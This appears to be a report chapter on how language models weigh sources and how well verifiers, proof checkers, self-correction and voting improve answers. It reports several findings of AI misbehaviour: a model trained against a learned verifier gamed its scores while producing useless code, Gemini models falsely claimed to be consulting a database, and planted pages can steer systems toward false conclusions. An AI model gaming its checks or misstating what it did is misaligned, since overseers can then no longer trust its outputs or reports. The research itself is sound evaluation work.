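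Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to find out how it will behave. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences for 15 pairs of source types in each of 13 models, or 195 cases. The stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also found that agreement between stated and actual preferences varied widely across models and sources.

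Newer models also strongly prefer some sources over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They looked at cases where the agent chose only one of two items, and one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agents tended to avoid, they typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they chose the worse item only 2% of the time.

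In a separate test, Song and colleagues kept the items the same and changed only the source labels. Every model chose an item more often when it carried a preferred label, so a source's name still affects what a model selects. But these experiments don't show that newer models share the ranking Schuster and colleagues found, because the models were choosing items rather than settling conflicting facts.

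A model's preference for a source can be reasonable when it reflects the source's expertise. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics but 19% of the time on computer vision.

A model can also change a source's claim while reporting it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), when official-sounding documents made a conflicting claim, Claude Sonnet failed to report the claim as written for about one in three documents. When asked to reason first, it reported only 10.3% of such claims faithfully, often because it treated the document as a parody or thought experiment. A system should therefore record what each source says before asking a model whether to believe it.

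### Errors the model already finds plausible

The weight a model gives to a piece of evidence also depends on which answers the model was already likely to give. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* tested this mainly with arithmetic, where the right answer is certain. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, for example, but a faulty calculator might report 137. The researchers measured how likely a model was to give each wrong answer on its own, then showed it one of those answers as if it came from a tool or a user.

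All nine models in this test were more likely to accept their own most common mistake than a similar wrong answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own mistake 65% of the time and the similar wrong answer 6% of the time. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more likely to mislead it than one that is wrong equally often in other ways. If a model already expects companies to cut emissions by about 30%, it may accept Harwick's figure too easily.

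The claimed source of an answer also had an effect. Models accepted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed it" than when the user introduced the number with "I believe the answer is". The median difference was about 18 percentage points, although nothing in the text proved that anyone had used a calculator.

In these tests, the models largely discounted an identical second message, whereas the models Schuster and colleagues studied gave repeated text a lot of weight. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can work out an arithmetic answer itself but has no other information about a fictional person's date of birth.

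Models sometimes accepted errors they were able to spot. In one set of logic puzzles, 12 models had to find values that satisfied a list of conditions. When solving the puzzles, each model adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed solutions it had judged invalid in a separate check. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution in the check but adopted all of them when solving the puzzles. If a verifier rejects a piece of evidence, a program should remove it or lower its weight, because the model may otherwise use it.

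### Pages planted to mislead

Someone who wants a system to reach a false conclusion can publish pages for it to find. Such pages work only if they appear in the search results and then outweigh the honest sources. The experiments on repetition and source labels suggest they may not need better evidence to outweigh them. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim with no named source was usually enough to make models prefer it to a claim with a named source.

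Fixed tiers offer some protection against deliberately misleading pages. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, weighting by source type reduced the retrieval of such pages in a collection of 120 health documents. The collection is very small compared with the web, and the method depends on identifying each page's source correctly.

Models can be poor at identifying sources. In one test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X. The model apparently didn't recognize that both names belonged to the same source. Khan and colleagues warn that a model could also make the opposite mistake and trust an impostor because its name resembles that of a source the model trusts.

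*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* recommends checking a source's identity with evidence that the source can't write itself. For example, a program could give files the weight of a regulator's report only if it had downloaded them from the regulator's known address. A page labelled as an official report would get no extra weight for the label. This check doesn't help if the regulator's own site carries a false figure.

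### Do tiers entrench official error?

A system that always ranks official sources highest will repeat their mistakes, and people who notice those mistakes may have no official standing. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that outside interests can lobby or capture an institution, and that marginalised people can be more credible than the official view. They conclude that no ranking is right in every context.

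This is a serious objection to strict rankings, in which a higher source always overrules a lower one. It is weaker against likelihood ratios, because enough independent evidence from lower-tier sources can outweigh an official statement. Suppose the regulator, which is right 90% of the time, says that soot from the Harwick plant did not increase. Three residents with their own monitors say that it did, and each is right 70% of the time. The regulator's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the residents' errors are independent, their combined ratio is (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7, which is enough to outweigh the regulator, though two residents' reports would not be. Assuming even odds at the start, the probability that soot increased is then 0.59.

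The residents' reports can change the verdict only if the system finds them. If source tiers affect search rankings, those reports may rank too low for anyone to read, and no later weighting can correct that. A safer design searches every tier for contrary evidence and then applies the weights. The system should also check how the regulator got its figures, because a regulator that relies on the company's measurements is not an independent source.

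## Is checking a claim easier than producing it?

Systems in which a language model checks its own answers or another model's rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

Checking can also help simply because the verifier has more information, as when it reads the regulator's table after a model has answered from memory. Whether checking a claim is easier than producing it matters most when the writer and the verifier know the same things.

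Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that people use the term for at least three things: gaps in computation, in recalling facts and in matters of taste. The evidence differs for each.

### Computation

The standard example is a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to set each variable in a list to true or false so that every condition in a second list is met. Each condition gives values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value given. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the conditions.

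3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. No one knows whether P and NP are the same. A proof that solving is harder than checking for a problem in NP would settle the question, so no such proof exists yet, although Davidson and colleagues write that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems.

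The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption: for some fixed c greater than 0, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The algorithm does not improve on existing methods for some other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

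The refutation makes no practical difference to the gap either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Language models can also learn to check answers they can't produce. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes models that learned to judge proposed cycles accurately but couldn't produce valid ones.

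A check can be easy to run and still be inaccurate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a widely used program for marking school maths problems. The program looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, so it marks many correct answers wrong when they are worded differently.

### Recalled facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so they could control everything a model learned about them. They trained two sizes of model from each of four open families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on ten paraphrases of each fact. They tested recall with questions such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and tested verification by asking whether a proposed answer, sometimes a wrong one, was correct.

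Models in all four families learned to verify facts before they could reliably recall them. At some points in training, they judged whether answers were correct with accuracy well above chance but recalled almost none. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off. One plausible reason is that a model has to produce a whole name to recall a fact, but only a "yes" or "no" to verify it.

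A different problem appeared when the researchers changed the answers to the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models recalled the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often omit this too. If the Harwick company first announced 30% and later corrected it to 22%, a model trained on both statements might confirm either figure.

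Larger commercial models showed a milder version of this. When asked about a week's music chart, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top 10 than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

The researchers also tested how well commercial models recalled and verified basketball scores. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score correctly 50% of the time. When given a score to judge, it accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time.

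Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their own version. If its two answers are independent, the probabilities are:

| Scores the model confirms | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true one | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only the false one | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

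When the model confirms exactly one of the two scores, that score is the true one about 97% of the time (0.704/0.728). But in 27% of disputes it confirms both or neither. A "yes" to one score is weaker evidence if the other hasn't been checked. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.12, or about 6.7, which raises a 50% probability to 87%.

Raw percentages like these make verification look better than it is, because a model that guesses "yes" or "no" will be right half the time. Across basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 recalled 45% of answers and judged 73% of proposed answers correctly. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would judge 72.5% correctly (0.45 + 0.55/2). The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recalled 65%, gives 82.5%, and it scored 83%. These averages therefore show no advantage for checking over recall beyond what guessing would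 produce. For the 2013 games, the calculation gives 75% for GPT 5.4, which averaged 84%, so the advantage seems real in that case.

The gap appears to be largest for facts that a model has partly learned. Davidson and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study, *Mind the Gap*, found no gap on a set of common factual questions. The model in that study had probably seen the answers often enough to both recall and verify them. At the other extreme, a model that has never seen the Harwick figures can neither recall nor verify them from memory.

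A model may still give a verdict on a claim when it is unsure of the fact. Some of the commercial models declined to recall facts they were unsure of, but none ever declined to verify one. Gemini models often wrote that they were checking a database, although as far as the researchers know they had no access to one. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning setting didn't solve the problem. The model recalled no more facts and accepted more statements, both true and false.

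### Matters of taste

People can recognise great writing without being able to produce it. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that language models also prefer the work of stronger models to their own, even though they can't match it. This evidence is weaker than the results on computation and facts because a preference can't be scored against a correct answer. Davidson and colleagues also cite work on other kinds of task in which models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them.

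Fact-checking systems make judgments of taste when they rate a report as clear or well organised. They need to keep these ratings separate from their verdicts on claims.

### Why a proof checker is a different kind of verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, set three requirements for a verifier. It has to be sound, meaning that the claims it accepts are true. Checking an answer has to take much less work than producing it. The verifier also has to resist gaming, so that a model trained to get its approval can't systematically get false claims accepted.

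Lean, a widely used proof assistant, comes close to meeting all three. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result. The check is also fast. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), one kernel can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

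A model judging evidence has no such rules to apply. If it has to decide whether the Harwick company and the regulator measured the same emissions, its verdict is an estimate based on what it learned in training. Running it again doesn't prove the verdict. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that repeated checks make a verifier more reliable if its errors are independent and it is already right most of the time in each case. A learned judge doesn't meet either condition just by repeating its verdict.

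Even Lean has had bugs. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a programming error. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says the developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. An older version of a second, independent checker had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug.

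Lean's developers now supply more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own consistency. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who created con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

A more persistent problem is that a formal statement may not mean what readers think. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He wrote a misleading version using a form of subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 minus 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed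 all six kernel checks because the statement as written was true.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that for many of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

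A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In such a case, a successful check in Lean establishes the formal theorem but doesn't validate the written argument.

People can rely on a proof that nobody fully understands. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation of the same hypothesis, lists human understanding of the proof as "some parts".

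### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers often use a verifier by having a model write many answers and submitting one that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how well this works. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An answer is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and the verifier accepts an answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system writes N answers and picks at random among the accepted ones, the probability that it submits a correct answer is

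(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and writing more answers doesn't change it.

For example, take a model that is right 20% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.18, s is 0.26, and the success rate can never exceed 69%. With ten answers, the success rate is 66%, and there is an 89% chance that at least one answer is correct. With 100 answers, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the system still submits a wrong answer about 31% of the time.

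The limit is much lower for hard questions. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the same verifier's limit is 16%, because many more of the answers it checks are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the related point that the more attempts a model needs before the verifier accepts one, the more likely the accepted answer is to be wrong.

Iyengar gives the example of an older model, Llama-3-8B, on a set of competition maths problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Adding judges may not help much, since on a related set of problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

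Other systems submit the answer with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar analysed an idealised case in which each answer's true quality and its verifier score are normally distributed with correlation r. The true quality then equals r times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Because choosing the highest score leaves this remainder at zero on average, the expected gain is r times the gain from a perfect verifier.

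Their simulation, with 20,000 trials for each setting, produced matching results. When choosing among 4,096 answers, a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain. A perfect verifier would need only about 18 answers to do equally well.

Real verifiers can do better or worse than this. In one small test, researchers searched for short programs that turned given inputs into given outputs. When they chose programs by running them, the average score rose from 0.08 to 0.83 as the number of candidates grew to 2,048. A learned verifier given only the programs' text did best with about 512 candidates. With 2,048, the true score of its choices fell to 0.10, although the scores it gave them kept rising.

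A larger test did not show the same collapse, although the researchers had expected it to. As the number of candidates grew, a weak verifier's results levelled off, while a stronger one's kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. A verifier's correlation with the true scores was also a poor guide to how well it chose among candidates. One language-model judge had a correlation of only 0.12 but achieved 74% of the perfect verifier's result when choosing among 32 programs.

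Training a model against a fixed verifier produced a clearer case of gaming. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small model to write Python programs and rewarded it according to a learned verifier's scores. Those scores rose throughout training, but the programs' scores on real tests rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the model came to write useless fragments. When the researchers regularly updated the verifier with real test results for 10% of the programs, the final test score was 0.40, compared with 0.46 when they rewarded the model directly on test results. These figures come from one training run for each method.

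Gaming a verifier doesn't require intent to deceive. In another experiment, the researchers asked a model to write correct programs and picked the one in each group of 32 that a judge overrated most. These programs misled the judge far more than programs the model had written to be subtly wrong, most of which worked anyway. Similarly, a research agent that writes 50 reports on Harwick and submits the highest-scoring one may select a report whose errors its verifier tends to miss.

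### When checking is as hard as producing

Checking a claim is easy when a single example settles it. If someone claims that the Harwick company once published a different figure, one document is enough to confirm it. To confirm that the company *never* published a different figure, the verifier has to search everything it published, just as the person making the claim should have done.

One failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong, but confirming that it is correct can require testing every possible input. In Lu's experiments, a checker does this for small programs whose inputs are each true or false. Eight inputs have 256 possible combinations, while 30 have more than a billion.

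Judging completeness is hard for a similar reason. Suppose a report is meant to list every fine the Harwick plant has received. A verifier can check each fine against a document, but it can't tell from the list whether any are missing. It has to search for fines itself, and if it uses the same search tool as the writer, it may miss the same ones. A more useful claim would be that a search of the regulator's register on a given date found three fines, because someone else can repeat that search.

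Checking a result is sometimes harder than producing it. Certain quantum computers can quickly generate samples from a complicated probability distribution. Aaronson points out in *Updates!* that checking these samples directly on an ordinary computer takes exponential time.

Claims about the past can be even harder to check. A verifier can quickly confirm that the regulator's table gives a fall of 8% at Harwick, but nobody can measure the plant's 2025 emissions again. To test the figure itself, an investigator would have to calculate the emissions from other records from that year, such as fuel bills.

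## How much does verification add over plain generation?

A model can be better at judging answers than at producing them and still gain little from checking its work. Verifier gain measures the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all generated answers that are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* because a verifier's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it helps. For example, if 95% of a model's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate and adds nothing.

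### Calculating verifier gain

The calculation uses the same quantities as the formula for choosing among many answers: p is the probability that an answer is correct, and t and f are the probabilities that the verifier accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

and verifier gain is this share minus p.

If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones, the gain from verification depends on how many of the 400 wrong answers the verifier also accepts.

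| | Verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 | 320 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 63% |
| Verifier gain | 22 points | 3 points |

A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the likelihood ratio t/f. This ratio is 3 for the first verifier, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.5, but only 1.125 for the second. Filtering helps only if t is greater than f. If the two are equal, acceptance carries no information, and if f is greater, filtering makes the answers worse.

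Filtering also requires extra answers. If the verifier accepts a share s of them, a system that keeps trying until one passes generates and checks 1/s answers on average, or about 1.5 with the first verifier. A stricter verifier that accepts 45% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones has the same ratio of 3, and its accepted answers are also 82% correct, but the system must generate and check about three answers.

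Rejecting a correct answer therefore slows the system down, while accepting a wrong one makes it less accurate. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) notes that this difference matters especially in step-by-step reasoning, where later steps build on an accepted error. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, independently. Without checking, it gets all ten right about 0.1% of the time. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, and the model retries each rejected step, each accepted step is right 90% of the time and all ten are right about 35% of the time. A verifier that never accepted a wrong step would raise that to 100%, even if it rejected many correct steps.

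The formula describes a system that tries each question once and drops the rejected answers. A system that keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer can gain less, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model is always right on one half of the questions and right 20% of the time on the other half, which still averages 60%. With the first verifier, only 43% of the accepted answers to the harder half are correct. That makes 71% of accepted answers correct overall, a gain of 11 points instead of 22.

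Verifier gain still predicted improvement well when Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of models. In each pair, one model wrote up to ten answers, stopping when the other accepted one. Pairs with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the calculated gain tracked actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

### Who should do the checking?

Lu and colleagues compared 37 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to social science. Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. The gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family.

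Models that answered questions more accurately were not better at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. When checking a model from another family, verifiers accepted more wrong answers if that model's solutions resembled their own.

The researchers suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while answering. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This fits the pattern of gains, but the presence of such phrases doesn't show whether the models caught any errors.

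Another likely reason is that models tend to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with wrong answers that six models had given to questions about medical images. The verifiers were not told which model had written each answer. Even after the analysis controlled for lenient verifiers and for errors that all verifiers miss, models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

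The benefit of verification also depends on the type of task. In tests by Lu and colleagues, checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules, but when it judges a factual answer from memory, it needs much the same knowledge as the model that gave it.

Using a different model can also help because that model is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one review with a review by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside reviewers, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model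 from that of a stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, did no better than the original model.

### Asking a model to correct itself

Self-correction goes further than filtering because the model rewrites its answer after criticising it. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, repeats this cycle several times. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces its original results for three OpenAI models. The method substantially improved performance on tasks such as writing dialogue, but raised accuracy in mathematics by only 0 to 0.2 percentage points.

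In 2023, however, Huang and colleagues showed that models often made their answers worse when they revised them without being told whether the first attempt was right (summarised in Mirzaei, 2026, *Sample More, Reflect Less*). Many of the gains that earlier studies had reported came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

Chain-of-Verification, also from 2023, replaces general criticism with specific questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them separately and then revises the draft. For Harwick, it might ask "By how much did the plant's emissions fall in 2025?" and answer without seeing the 30% figure again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared this kind of checking with Self-Refine on eight models. Overall, the questions raised the share of wrong answers the models caught from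 55% to 59% without causing more false alarms, and they led to better corrections in six of the eight models.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains why results vary so much. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

Revision can lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right, because the model has many correct answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, got 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right at first. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers (122) and spoiled 5.4% of its correct ones (159), so accuracy fell. At the same rates, revision would have raised accuracy only if the model had started below about 87%.

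Across 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 on reading questions. Some gains were very large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43% on school mathematics problems. But 17% is suspiciously low, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 70% right in one attempt when Mirzaei used questions from the same benchmark. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a second chance to work out the answer.

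Training can make self-checking more useful. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at judging both their own work and another model's.

### Rereading an answer or looking for new evidence

In most of these experiments, the model had nothing new to read on its second attempt. *SAFE* (2026) notes that a model may miss its own errors, especially when they depend on what the evidence shows. Its system uses a separate verifier to compare each reasoning step with the supplied documents. In the Harwick example, a model has to open the regulator's table to find the 8% figure, because rereading its own sentence about a 30% cut will not reveal the error.

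*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison, because it tests DeepVerifier, a system that checks the work of research agents, with and without the ability to look things up. DeepVerifier summarises what the agent did at each step and compares those steps with a list of 13 common kinds of failure, such as relying on a secondary source. It then writes up to three questions about the weakest points. A search agent answers them, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

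The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, a model judged the answer without new searches. The other could search but had to check the whole answer without first breaking the job into questions. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong, which gives the counts and gains below.

| Version | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) | F1 for catching errors | Verifier gain |
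|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 73.2 | 23 points |
| Without separate questions | 20 | 3 | 61.5 | 14 points |
| Without new searches | 6 | 0 | 25.0 | 4 points |

The "12%–48%" improvement that Wan and colleagues report is the difference in F1, in percentage points, between the full system and the two simpler ones. F1 here measures how well the system recognises wrong answers. The agent's own accuracy improved by much less.

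Without new searches, the judge caught obvious failures but missed nearly everything else. The version that searched without separate questions tended to solve the whole task again, so it repeated some of the agent's mistakes. The full system caught the most errors but also rejected about a fifth of the correct answers.

### Research agents with and without a verifier

Wan and colleagues also gave DeepVerifier's findings to the agent as feedback so that it could try again after a rejection. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, the accuracy of an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds and ended at 59% after ten. Accuracy peaked early because fewer errors were left to fix, while the verifier kept rejecting some correct answers, which the agent then changed.

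Nearly all of the improvement came from tasks that required web browsing, where accuracy rose by 11 points over the ten rounds. On other tasks, such as reasoning and working with files, it rose by just over one point. This would fit with the benefit coming mainly from new evidence, but with GPT-4.1, accuracy rose by between two and three points on both kinds of task.

PTAH, a system that writes illustrated research reports, seems to depend even more on its verifier. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran it on 100 tasks without the verifier. Fourteen tasks failed during planning and another 18 during research, so only 68 produced a report. The planning failures came from malformed output, repetition and incorrect tool calls. The verifier normally catches such problems with fixed rules and sends the work back. These checks keep the system running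 but do little to establish whether its claims are true.

The 68 finished reports also had lower citation accuracy, at 30% compared with 88% for the complete system. But PTAH ran only 5.1 searches per task without its verifier and 12.8 with it, so part of the difference may come from finding more evidence. WebThinker, a simpler agent in the same comparison, ran 5.9 searches and reached 61% citation accuracy. PTAH's low score without the verifier may therefore reflect how heavily its design relies on it, and removing the verifier doesn't show how much one would add to a system designed to work without it.

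### Does the gain survive an equal budget?

A verifier uses computing power that the system could have used to generate more answers or run more searches, so a fair test gives the same amount of computing power to systems with and without a verifier. The usual alternative to verification is self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer.

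Mirzaei compared this kind of voting with seven other methods on mathematics problems, using small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) and counting every token (a word or piece of a word) that the models generated. In 36 comparisons using the same number of tokens, no method was reliably better than voting, and voting was reliably better in ten. In all ten, the other method asked the model to inspect its own work. Even with the largest model, Self-Refine scored 4 to 6 points lower than voting.

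One of these methods, Reflexion, lets the model decide whether to try again. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again. A developer looking only at the final scores could easily have missed that the check had done nothing.

Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing from the same eight solutions by each model: having the model pick the best one, and taking the most common answer. Taking the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. For the largest, the difference was 1 to 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

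A larger model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B choose among 12 of its own solutions. Voting beat the model's own choice on five of seven benchmarks, including olympiad mathematics (65.4% to 62.2%), and practically tied on the other two. The best method was to have several different models solve each problem independently and take the answer that most of them reached, which scored 72.6% on the olympiad problems. This is closer to collecting second opinions than to checking, and it fails when the models share a misconception. On a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, all the models gave the same wrong answer 14% of the time.

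Checks can take a lot of computing power even when they work. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning when judging a solution, and had it judge each one up to 32 times. With equal numbers of solutions, this beat voting, which picks the most common answer. But the researchers counted each check as using twice the computing power of a solution, so one solution with 32 checks used as much as 65 solutions without any. With equal computing power, voting did better at most budgets. The verifier needed eight times the computing power to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The extra computing power was easier to justify on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

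*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has models check each step, and gives no answer if the chain doesn't pass. On 100 difficult science questions, the first answers were right 56.3% of the time. The answers that passed were right 87.6% of the time, but only 35% of attempts produced one.

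Voting, which here means asking each question eight times and answering only when enough of the responses agree, used about as many generated tokens as checking. It also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were correct. The margin of error on the difference between the two methods runs from 8 points in favour of voting to 18 in favour of checking, so most of the 31-point improvement could have come from agreement alone.

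Trained verifiers have done better than voting in some equal-budget tests. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier scores two answers, and the model generates more only if both look wrong. With answers from Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% on a 2025 mathematics competition using a quarter fewer tokens than voting. The method in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) checks individual steps while the model is still writing, and it beat a weighted vote by 3.7 points at a similar nominal budget. Its verifier had 7 billion parameters and the model it guided had 1.5 billion, so a budget that counts attempts understates the compute used for checking.

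Verification shows its clearest advantage over plain generation in web search, when both methods use equal resources. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. One question is to identify a video game released in 1992 from several facts about other games in its series. Finding the game could require looking through hundreds of candidates, but checking a proposed one takes only a few searches. The model GLM-4.5 used about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one.

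When the agent answered each question eight times, voting was 35.7% accurate. Raising the number of answers to 32 increased accuracy to 40.8% but took about 560 more searches. Adding a verifier to the original eight answers increased it to 45% with about 100 more searches. A second model, K2, showed the same pattern. The test had only 100 questions, so the exact size of the verifier's advantage is uncertain, but it did at least about as well as voting on 32 answers, with about a fifth of the extra searches.

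Many research questions don't come with such a list of conditions. To check how far Harwick's emissions fell, a verifier has to find the regulator's figures, which is most of the work of answering the question. Voting wouldn't be a good alternative either, because an agent that finds the company's statement and its reprints in every attempt will give the same wrong answer each time. A fairer comparison would give the original agent the verifier's search budget and instruct it to look for contrary evidence.

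### Better answers, better warnings and better records

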